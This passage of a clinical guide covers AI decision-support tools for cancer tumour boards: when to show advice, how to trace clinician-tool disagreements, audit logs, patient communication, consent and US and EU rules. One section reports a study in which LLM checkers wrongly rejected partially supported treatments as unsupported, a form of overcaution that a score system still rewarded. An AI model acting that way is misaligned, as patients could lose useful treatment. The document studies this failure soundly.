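In Mainz, preparing a case took about 15 minutes, including running both models. Because a doctor already checks every submission before the meeting, Buhr and colleagues estimate the extra time at a few minutes per case, plus a few more for the board to discuss the advice. Many boards do not have that much time. A Cancer Research UK review, cited in University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025), found that British teams often discuss each patient for less than two minutes. For a list of 30 patients, three extra minutes each would add an hour and a half to a one-hour meeting.

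A board could save time by having a colleague compare its decisions with the tool's advice afterwards and bring back the cases where they differ. The colleague should also bring back a few randomly chosen cases where they agree, because the board and the tool can make the same mistake.

There are good arguments for showing the advice earlier. Buhr and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may find it harder to abandon a decision they have already made. Learning that a scan is missing is also much more useful a week before the meeting than at the end of it. According to the Cancer Research UK review, gaps in information postpone 7% of cases. ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* reports two studies in which professionals made fewer errors and agreed more with AI support. The fall in errors is the better argument, since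 agreement can rise without a gain in accuracy.

Most of these benefits don't require anyone to see a treatment recommendation. The hospital can run the tool before the meeting to list missing results and contradictions in the record, and keep the recommendation and score hidden until the board has decided. Such a list would have produced the one improvement in Mainz. Patients may also prefer the board to decide first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants read about imaginary consultations, and their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor formed a view before reading its output.

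Oxford's TrustedMDT could be used in this way because separate agents handle each task. One summarises the patient's record, another works out the stage, and a third drafts a treatment recommendation. *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University* reports that the third agent draws on NCCN and European guidelines, and lists Microsoft among the project's funders. Clinicians use the system inside Microsoft Teams, where they can add information and question its reasoning during the meeting.

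*The TrustedMDT multi-agent AI copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) sets out a protocol for a two-phase evaluation. In the first phase, researchers compare the system's output on anonymous cases with expert decisions. In the second, clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals use it in simulated meetings. The University of Oxford says the tool will need further studies before it can be considered safe enough for clinical practice. As of early October 2026, the team does not appear to have published results from either phase, so the pilot is not yet evidence for or against using such a system with patients.

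### Finding the source of a disagreement

Most disagreements are partial. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards* (De la Torre-Trillo, Yáñez Castillo and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with a Spanish board on 98 cases, most of them prostate cancer. The model's advice fully matched the board's in 55 cases, was correct but incomplete in 23, and mixed correct and incorrect elements in 18. Only two answers completely contradicted the board's decision. The clinician should therefore identify which part differs, such as the aim, the treatment, the order of treatments or a request for more tests.

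In the Spanish study, some of the model's errors came from misclassifying how far prostate cancer had spread, and others from putting treatments in the wrong order. Sometimes the model proposed a different treatment that was also acceptable. De la Torre-Trillo and colleagues note that board members sometimes disagree with each other too. When the model and the board disagree, that is a reason for clinicians to look for the cause rather than use the confidence score to settle the matter.

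| Source of the disagreement | How to find it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing input | Compare both plans with the original reports | Correct the fact and run the case again |
| Outdated guideline | Check which edition each plan follows | Follow the current edition if it covers this patient |
| Different goal | Ask what each plan is meant to achieve | Ask the patient which goal matters more |
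| Real uncertainty | Facts, edition and goal are the same, but the plans still differ | Order a test if its result could change the plan; otherwise ask a second specialist |

If the 66-year-old says he dreads incontinence more than several months of hormone drugs, the urologist can plan radiotherapy even though the tool ranks surgery first. The plan differs because of his goal, and no fact about his cancer is in dispute. The note might read: "Tool advised surgery (92%). Inputs checked. Plan is radiotherapy with hormone treatment, because avoiding incontinence is his priority."

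The next four cases are invented, one for each outcome.

A man has prostate cancer that has spread to one spot in his pelvis and one in a rib. His oncologist plans hormone drugs and radiotherapy to the prostate, an option for men with few metastases. The tool recommends chemotherapy instead of the radiotherapy. Its case summary lists four metastases because it counted the same two spots on two scans. The oncologist corrects the number and reruns the case. The tool now recommends her plan, and she keeps it.

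Some disagreements justify changing the plan. Suppose a surgeon plans breast-conserving surgery followed by radiotherapy for a woman with a breast tumour. The tool recommends mastectomy and cites an old letter, which the surgeon had not seen, about radiotherapy to her chest for lymphoma at the age of 24. The surgeon confirms the dose with the hospital that treated her. A second full course could seriously damage the tissue, so the surgeon withdraws the original plan and discusses mastectomy with the patient. The letter would justify this change even if the tool's confidence score were only 55%.

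**Ordering a test.** An oncologist plans immunotherapy for a woman who has never smoked and has advanced lung cancer. The tool advises waiting for the tumour's genetic test results. If the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, a targeted drug is usually a better first treatment. The result could change the plan and the patient is well enough to wait, so the oncologist checks that the laboratory has the sample and asks for an urgent result.

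A model's requests for tests need the same scrutiny as its treatment recommendations. In Mainz, gpt-oss-20b mentioned PET-CT, a whole-body scan, for 13 of the 17 patients, and for five of them it gave no further recommendation without one. The board wanted the scan for one patient, and another patient had already had it. Before ordering a test, the clinician should be able to name a result that would change the treatment. If every plausible result leads to the same plan, the test only adds delay, cost and sometimes radiation.

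**Asking a second specialist.** A man's prostate cancer has returned after radiotherapy, apparently only in the prostate, and his urologist is considering surgery to remove it. The tool lists hormone drugs and further radiotherapy but not surgery. GPT-4o also omitted surgery in one of the two Spanish cases where it disagreed completely with the board. The man's scans are up to date and a biopsy has confirmed the recurrence. Surgery after radiotherapy is difficult and carries a high risk of incontinence, and no further test would show whether it is worth that risk for him. The urologist refers him to a surgeon who often does this operation, and sends the scans and pathology but not the tool's recommendation or their own, so that the second opinion is independent.

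### When clinician and tool agree

Agreement between the clinician and the tool is more reassuring when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If each answers a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The chance is lower if they tend to make the same mistakes.

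| How their mistakes arise | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|
| All mistakes are unrelated | 94% |
| Half of each one's mistakes come from a shared guideline | 86% |
| All mistakes come from a shared guideline | 80% |

In the last row, agreement adds nothing, because a clinician and a tool that rely on the same outdated page or incorrect pathology report will always agree. Agreement is more informative when the two have used different evidence, for example when a prediction from trial data supports a plan the clinician took from a guideline. The clinician should still do step 2 when the tool agrees with them.

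Some software shows several AI agents reaching a consensus, which can look like a meeting of specialists. *TumorBoard* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent system for brain tumours, warns that fluent consensus can conceal circular agreement, in which agents repeat each other's claims without independent support. The paper credits an improvement to the extra agents only if they still outperform a single model that gets the same information and produces the same amount of text. A vendor that advertises agreement between five agents should be able to show this comparison.

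### Automated second checks

Separate software can also catch mistakes by checking each recommendation. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a test for such checkers with 500 synthetic lung cancer cases. Each case pairs a patient with a proposed drug, and the checker has to choose one of four labels. The illustrative examples here use osimertinib, a drug for tumours with certain EGFR mutations.

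| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence fits and the record is complete enough to judge | A fit patient with advanced cancer and a suitable mutation |
| Partially supported | The drug has a sound rationale, but an oncologist must review something about the patient | The same mutation in someone who spends most of the day in bed |
| Unsupported | The evidence does not support the drug for this tumour | A tumour with no EGFR mutation |
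| Insufficient information | A critical fact is missing | Nobody has recorded the stage |

Of the 500 cases, 200 contained no planted error. The other 300 each contained one of five kinds of error, with 60 cases of each kind: a drug that did not match the mutation, a drug supported only in another type of cancer, a missing critical fact, a harmless or unproven gene variant presented as a target, and a suitable drug recommended without a necessary caveat.

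Ashrafi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, with four prompting methods each. The models were good at catching clearly wrong drugs, and approved at most 2.2% of unsupported treatments. But they failed to use the label "partially supported" in 83% to 100% of the cases that needed it, although the prompts defined it. Ashrafi and colleagues call this over-refusal, which describes only some of the mistakes. With the most accurate prompt, GPT-4o rejected 29 of the 60 partially supported treatments as unsupported and approved the other 31 without the caveat. As a result, a patient could miss a useful drug or get one she is too frail for.

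A single safety score can hide both problems. The study's score is partly based on whether a checker gives a bad recommendation any label except "supported", so a checker that rejects too much can still score well. One version of GPT-4o scored 90.9 out of 100 with only 55% of its labels correct. Even with the most accurate prompt, a quarter of GPT-4o's "unsupported" labels were wrong. Planted errors made up three-fifths of the study's cases, so false alarms would probably be a larger share of all alarms in a clinic where errors are rarer. Clinicians who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

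Ashrafi and colleagues also built MTB-AuditAgent, which applies fixed rules instead of using an LLM. It checks whether the drug matches the mutation, looks for missing facts, and chooses a label. It labelled 91% of cases correctly, approved no unsupported treatments, and missed only 7% of the "partially supported" cases. These results overstate its accuracy, because the same team designed its rules and the reference labels. When the researchers removed five tumour profiles from its knowledge base, its accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 48%, because it relabelled sound treatments as "insufficient information". A hospital that failed to update such a checker could expect it to flag new drugs in the same way.

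The borderline labels are also hard for people. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases. One matched the reference every time and the other matched it in 34. Seven of the 16 disagreements were about missing facts. The second oncologist would accept a drug on molecular evidence alone when the record did not show the patient's fitness or previous treatment. An automated check is therefore best used to flag clear mismatches and missing facts, and an oncologist should review all borderline cases.

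### What a department should log

In interviews with 19 people who work in cancer care or medical AI, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, heard that AI tools save time, but also that they can lead to over-reliance and less critical review of results. A department will notice such a change only if it keeps records. For each case, it should log:

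- the clinician's plan and confidence before seeing the advice;
- the tool's recommendation, score, software version and guideline edition;
- the final decision, the source of any disagreement and the reason for the choice;
- any override, in which the clinician rejects the tool's advice;
- any reversal, in which the department later undoes a decision, for example because a second look at the scans changes the stage;
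- what happened to the patient, including complications, treatment stopped early, recurrence, survival, and side effects that the patient reports.

The override rate means little by itself. If clinicians reject 2% of recommendations, the tool may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. Specialists who do not know which plan came from the tool can review a sample of the disagreements. In an invented log of 200 cases, clinicians first disagreed with the tool in 50. They switched to its advice in 35 of these, and the reviewers judged 20 of the switches right and 15 wrong. They overrode it in the other 15, and the reviewers judged nine of the overrides right and six wrong. The clinicians therefore followed 20 of the tool's 26 good recommendations (77%) and 15 of its 24 bad ones (63%). The tool led to a net gain of five better decisions, but the clinicians were poor at spotting its bad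 advice. These figures can be calculated only if the log includes the clinicians' first plan.

Outcomes take longer to interpret. Patients whose doctors override the tool may be frailer or have more unusual cancers than the rest, so simply comparing survival between the two groups would be misleading. Early signs such as emergency admissions are more useful for spotting a problem quickly, and each one should prompt a case review.

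A department should suspend the tool at once if it mixes up two patients' data, if its advice contributes to serious harm or nearly does, if the vendor changes the model without notice, or if a new guideline makes part of its advice unsafe. For slower declines, the department should set a limit in advance. If it expects reviewers to accept 90% of recommendations, it could have them check 20 each month and suspend the tool when they reject five or more. A tool with a 90% acceptance rate would fail this check in about 4% of months, and one that had fallen to 70% would fail in about 76%. Even at 90%, the tool would have about a 41% chance of failing at least once in a year, so a suspension should start an investigation and not automatically end the contract.

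These limits are suggestions and do not come from a trial. A department with few patients may need to review every case to reach 20. During a suspension, clinicians go back to the guideline and the tumour board. The department repeats its local audit on the corrected version before turning the recommendations back on.

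## Explaining the output to the patient, consent and responsibility

The urologist has established that surgery and radiotherapy with hormone drugs are both sound options for the 66-year-old. He now has to explain them, with "surgery, 92%" still on his screen. He could do it badly:

> "The computer is 92% sure that surgery is best for you. It cuts the risk of the cancer progressing by 62%, and most men do well afterwards. The alternative is radiotherapy, but that can upset your bowels, and you'd need months of hormone drugs."

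The 62% is a relative reduction, and it compares surgery with active surveillance. Radiotherapy reduces the risk just as much, but the man would never guess that, because he has heard only the benefits of surgery and only the harms of radiotherapy. A better explanation uses the ProtecT figures for both:

> "Surgery and radiotherapy with hormone drugs are both good treatments for your cancer. In a large trial, about 8 in 100 men had signs of the cancer progressing within ten years, whichever treatment they had. Your cancer is more aggressive than most in that trial, so your risk is probably higher, but I can't say exactly how much. The side effects differ. Six years after surgery, 13 in 100 men had moderate or severe trouble with leaking urine, and 50 in 100 had trouble with erections. After radiotherapy, 5 in 100 had trouble with leaking and 36 in 100 had trouble with erections. Bowel trouble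 was uncommon by then after either treatment. Some of these problems were more common in the first months, and this sheet has those figures. The hormone drugs can also cause hot flushes and tiredness. Which of these would bother you most?"

Every figure is a number out of 100, and each comparison uses the same time span for both treatments. The denominator is fixed because "1 in 20" can sound like more than "1 in 8" to someone who notices only that 20 is larger than 8.

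The second version leaves out the 92%. If the man asks about the software, the urologist can tell him that it listed both treatments and put surgery first, before anyone had asked him about side effects.

### Why "92% sure" misleads

A patient who hears that a computer is 92% sure will probably take this as his chance of being cured, or the chance that surgery is the right treatment for him. The vendor says 92% is the estimated chance that a panel of specialists would accept the tool's first choice. The patient may also take the remaining 8% as the chance that radiotherapy is right, although the same panel might accept radiotherapy just as often.

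Patients need to hear about uncertainty, described in terms of what could happen to them. The chemotherapy figures below are the invented ones used earlier for Joan and Maria.

| What is uncertain | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| What will happen to this patient | "Out of 100 women like you, 4 avoid a recurrence because of chemotherapy. Nobody can tell whether you would be one of them." |
| How accurate the estimate is | "Our best estimate is 4 in 100, but it could be as low as 1 or as high as 7." |
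| Whether the evidence fits the patient | "Most men in the trial had less aggressive cancer than yours." |
| Whether the software is reliable | "We haven't checked how often the program is right for patients like you, so I'm not relying on its score." |

In advanced cancer, the clinician also has to explain what the treatment is for. FreeCME's *How to Talk With Patients About Complex Oncology Decisions*, an article for physicians, cites large studies in which many people with advanced lung or colorectal cancer did not realise that chemotherapy was unlikely to cure them. A woman who hears that a drug "works in 30%" may think she has a 30% chance of cure. The oncologist could instead say that the drug shrinks the cancer for a time in about 30 of 100 women, but nobody expects it to remove the cancer for good.

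FreeCME recommends describing every option, including supportive care, under the same headings: its aim, realistic benefit, main harms, visits, monitoring, common reasons for stopping and effect on daily life. Doctors often mention supportive care only as what happens when treatment stops.

### How wording affects understanding and trust

Experiments support the advice to use counts and absolute differences. A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues found that people understood test results better as counts than as percentages. They understood relative and absolute risk reductions about equally well, but perceived relative reductions as larger and found them more persuasive. Many of the experiments used hypothetical choices, so the effect on real cancer decisions is less certain.

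In a series of experiments published in 2020, van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a figure lowered people's trust in it only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the true number might be higher or lower reduced trust more. This suggests that clinicians who worry about losing a patient's trust by admitting uncertainty would do better to say "between 1 and 7 in 100" than "we can't be sure". However, the figures in the experiments concerned subjects such as unemployment and migration, and a frightened patient might react differently.

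Patients disagree about whether pictures help. *An Information Tool Incorporating Real-World Outcome Data* describes a tool for women with metastatic breast cancer, with animated pictograms for use during the consultation. The 18 women who tested it generally thought it was well structured. Some thought it would help patients take in information, while others doubted that it added anything or worried that watching a screen while listening to the doctor would be too much. The clinician can offer the pictures and let the patient decide whether to look at them during the consultation or at home.

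Patients also differ in how much they want to know and decide. FreeCME cites a meta-analysis in which about 26% of patients preferred an active role in treatment decisions, 49% a shared role and 25% a more passive one. Most still expect a recommendation from their doctor. The urologist might say, "Because avoiding incontinence matters more to you than avoiding hormone drugs, I recommend radiotherapy." The patient can see how his priorities led to this advice, and can say so if the urologist has misunderstood them.

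### What patients think of AI in treatment decisions

Researchers held nine focus groups about Watson for Oncology with 46 patients who had breast, lung or colorectal cancer. Most liked the idea of using it, provided that it supplemented their physician's judgement. They wanted strict checks that its data were accurate and complete, and they worried that physicians would rely on it too much. Later experiments on automation bias suggest that this worry was reasonable. Focus groups cannot show how common such concerns are.

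*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams* (Lee and Lee, 2020) reports a survey at a Korean hospital that compared patients whose tumour board used Watson with patients whose board did not. Perceptions of the hospital improved for 86.8% of the Watson group and 71.2% of the other group. The Watson group also gave slightly higher ratings for clear explanations, 9.53 points against 9.24. The technology may have impressed patients, or the two groups may have differed in other ways. A better opinion of the hospital is also not evidence that the treatment advice was sound.

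*Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care*, a survey from late 2024, reports how comfortable 330 cancer patients were with different uses of AI. About 80% were comfortable with AI in cancer screening and 78% with its use for exercise advice. Diagnosis was among the uses they were least comfortable with, at 70%. This order suggests that patients accept AI most readily when a mistake would seem less serious or a doctor would have time to catch it.

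### Asking for consent

In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 204 US oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023. They found that 81.4% thought patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, compared with 56.4% for diagnosis. Oncologists with no AI training had about 2.6 times the odds of wanting consent for treatment decisions compared with those who had training. Training may make AI seem more routine, or oncologists who are already comfortable with AI may be more likely to seek training.

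Just over half of the oncologists who received the survey answered it, and most did so before LLMs were common in clinics. Their views may have changed since.

Consent to AI is separate from consent to treatment. The 66-year-old can agree to radiotherapy after hearing its benefits and harms, whether or not software was involved, but he may also care if software ranked his options or his record left the hospital. Clinicians don't ask permission to open a guideline, and few patients would want them to. Clinicians have more reason to ask when a tool ranks treatments, infers the patient's preferences or sends his data to an outside company.

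It also matters when the patient is asked, because a urologist who has already read "surgery, 92%" cannot forget it if the patient then objects. The hospital could explain the tool in the appointment letter, or the urologist could ask before running it: "We have a program that compares your results with treatment guidelines. It makes suggestions, and I check them and make my own recommendation. Are you happy for me to use it?" If the patient says no, the urologist can still use the guideline and consult the tumour board.

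### When the clinician and the tool disagree

Hantel and colleagues also gave the oncologists a scenario in which an FDA-approved AI model selected a different drug regimen from the one they had planned. The most common response, chosen by 36.8%, was to present both regimens and let the patient decide. Compared with oncologists in other practices, those at academic centres had about three times the odds of choosing the AI's regimen over their own and 2.6 times the odds of leaving the decision to the patient.

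Yet only 23% of the oncologists thought patients needed to be able to explain how such a model works. Hantel and colleagues call this paradoxical, since patients would have to choose between recommendations without being expected to understand where one came from. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Hantel later said the finding showed that many physicians are unsure how to act or counsel patients when AI disagrees with them.

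If two treatments are medically sound and differ in their side effects, the patient should hear about both, even when the software and the oncologist agree on one. An oncologist who withheld the software's option because they disliked it would take away a choice that belongs to the patient.

Telling a patient that the tool and the oncologist disagree can also shift the burden of the decision onto her. Suppose Maria's oncologist says, "I'd advise against chemotherapy, but the computer recommends it, so it's up to you." Maria now has to decide which adviser to trust, and she knows less about both than her oncologist does. If the cancer returns, she may blame herself for choosing the wrong one. The oncologist should find the reason for the disagreement before the consultation. If the tool was given the wrong tumour stage, its recommendation is a mistake and shouldn't be offered as an option.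 If the tool gives more weight to preventing recurrence than the oncologist does, Maria can consider whether sparing 4 in 100 women a recurrence would be worth the side effects to her.

Sometimes the oncologist cannot find out why she and the AI disagree. She should then tell the patient that the evidence is unclear, give her own recommendation and offer a second opinion. About a quarter of patients prefer a passive role, and they would particularly dislike having to choose between doctor and computer without an explanation.

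### Patients who arrive with a chatbot's advice

Patients can also consult an LLM themselves. *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source* (Moser, Buchecker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 400 radiotherapy patients in Munich and 200 professionals, mostly doctors and nurses, conducted between March 2024 and February 2025. Only 18.2% of patients had ever interacted with an AI such as ChatGPT, compared with 69.5% of professionals. Even fewer patients may have asked one about their cancer. Use has probably grown since the survey.

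Of the professionals, 77% thought patients would rely more on LLMs, while 28.7% of patients were interested in using one themselves. These answers don't really conflict, because the professionals were predicting what patients in general would do. Patients with a strong interest in shared decision-making had 3.4 times the odds of being interested in LLMs, so patients who bring a chatbot's advice to clinic may often be those who most want to take part in the decision. About two-thirds of patients expected to keep trusting physicians more than LLMs.

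Suppose the 66-year-old brings a printout in which a chatbot recommends active surveillance. The urologist should ask what he typed. If he entered his age and a PSA of 8 but left out Grade Group 3, the chatbot's advice may have been for a low-risk cancer, for which surveillance is the preferred option. The urologist can show him the grade on the biopsy report and explain why it changes the advice. This takes a minute or two and teaches him more than telling him to ignore chatbots would.

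The urologist should also ask what led the man to consult the chatbot. A man who typed "how to treat prostate cancer without incontinence" has stated a priority more clearly than he might on a form. If the chatbot suggests a treatment the urologist had not considered, he should check it against the guideline, as he would a suggestion from the hospital's own tool.

Many patients know little about radiotherapy. Moser and colleagues suggest that an LLM could also give them personalised information in plain language before treatment, ideally using material retrieved from trusted sources. In their survey, 43% of patients supported physicians using LLMs in this way, but only 16.5% believed that LLMs could provide all the information needed for a shared decision. They also cite a study by Reis and colleagues in which people were less willing to follow medical advice when AI had helped produce it.

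The survey measured attitudes and did not test whether any LLM-written information was accurate or helped patients choose. The patients were already having radiotherapy, so most had already made their main treatment decision. Until a department has tested its own system, giving the LLM an approved leaflet to rewrite in simpler words would be safer than letting it answer without a source text. A clinician should then check that the rewritten version still includes every harm and that its numbers, time spans and treatment plan are right for the patient.

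### What the law requires and what professional bodies advise

Clinicians who use software still owe their patients a duty of care. In negligence cases in the United States and England, courts broadly ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same situation. Having followed the tool's recommendation is therefore a weak defence if a competent urologist would have noticed the wrong Grade Group. Overriding the tool does not prove negligence, even if the patient does badly.

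Clinicians must also tell patients about the important risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives to it. In England and about half of US states, they must disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient, while most other states require them to disclose what a reasonable physician would. Whether they must mention AI depends on the place. Texas, for example, has required providers since January 2026 to tell patients when using AI in their care.

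Professional bodies ask for more. In its 2024 principles for AI in oncology, ASCO says that patients and clinicians should know when AI contributes to care, and that developers should take responsibility for their models. ESMO, the European oncology society, says in its 2025 guidance on LLMs that tools for clinicians should be validated and that humans should be clearly accountable for clinical decisions. The two positions are compatible, since a developer can be responsible for a faulty model and a clinician for relying on it carelessly. Neither document is law, but a court may treat professional guidance as evidence of good practice.

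### US rules for decision-support software

US law treats some decision-support software as a medical device and excludes the rest. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated January 29. It replaced versions issued in 2022 and on January 6, 2026, and FDA still listed it as final in early September. Software for clinicians is excluded only if it meets four conditions set by statute.

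| Condition | Would the urologist's tool meet it? |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, laboratory test signals or patterns such as gene sequences | Yes, if it uses the PSA result and the written pathology report; no, if it reads the biopsy slides |
| Displays or analyses medical information, such as records and guidelines | Probably |
| Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Yes, if it gives the urologist a ranked list; no, if it gives the patient one |
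| Lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice | Probably not, if it shows only "92%" |

Two FDA examples show how the last condition works. Software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs can stay outside the device rules if it identifies the full study reports, explains the ranking and shows which studies best match the patient. Similar software that ranks depression treatments is a device if it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

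The FDA recommends that developers meet the same condition by describing the intended patients, the data the software needs, how they built and validated it, and any missing information about the case. The urologist needs largely the same facts to check the score. But the recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

In January, the FDA softened its position on tools that show a single recommendation, according to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The agency will not enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. That would not cover software that recommended only surgery to the 66-year-old's urologist, because radiotherapy is also appropriate.

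The FDA has not reviewed the accuracy of recommendations or confidence scores from software that falls outside the device rules. It set the fourth condition partly because of the risk of automation bias, reasoning that clinicians who can review the basis for advice need not rely mainly on the software. That is sensible, but the doctors in the lung immunotherapy experiment saw what had driven each prediction and still followed most of the wrong ones. A hospital therefore needs its own audit even if the vendor shows that its product is legally exempt.

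The FDA is also considering rules for devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper from August that proposes competency assessments loosely modelled on physician training, followed by monitoring after release. The paper is not even draft guidance and sets no requirements. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to a patient any less directive. This matters for patients like the man with the printout, who might have decided on surveillance before he reached the clinic.

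### Human oversight in the EU

The EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals will have to assign this oversight to staff with suitable training and authority.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The second group includes many medical devices, so for a treatment tool that needs outside certification as a device, the duties would probably start in 2028. Even then, the legal power to override a tool will help patients only if clinicians have the time and information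 to notice when it is wrong.

### Sharing responsibility

In the US survey of oncologists, Hantel and colleagues found that 90.7% thought developers should be responsible for legal problems caused by AI, while 47.1% chose physicians and 43.1% chose hospitals. Respondents could choose more than one. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups also asked the FDA in October 2026 to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools.

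That argument is strong when only the developer can see the fault. The urologist cannot inspect the training data, and only 27.9% of the surveyed oncologists were confident they could judge how representative a model's data were. Still, 76.5% thought oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, so many accept a duty they don't feel able to carry out.

The argument is weaker for mistakes in using the tool. Suppose the 66-year-old has surgery he would not have chosen if he had understood the options. If the vendor hid poor validation results, the vendor deserves much of the blame. If the hospital's audit had shown that the score was unreliable and managers left it on the screen, the hospital shares the blame. If the urologist told the man that the computer was 92% sure and never mentioned that radiotherapy controls the cancer equally well, the urologist is at fault, even if the software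 worked as intended.
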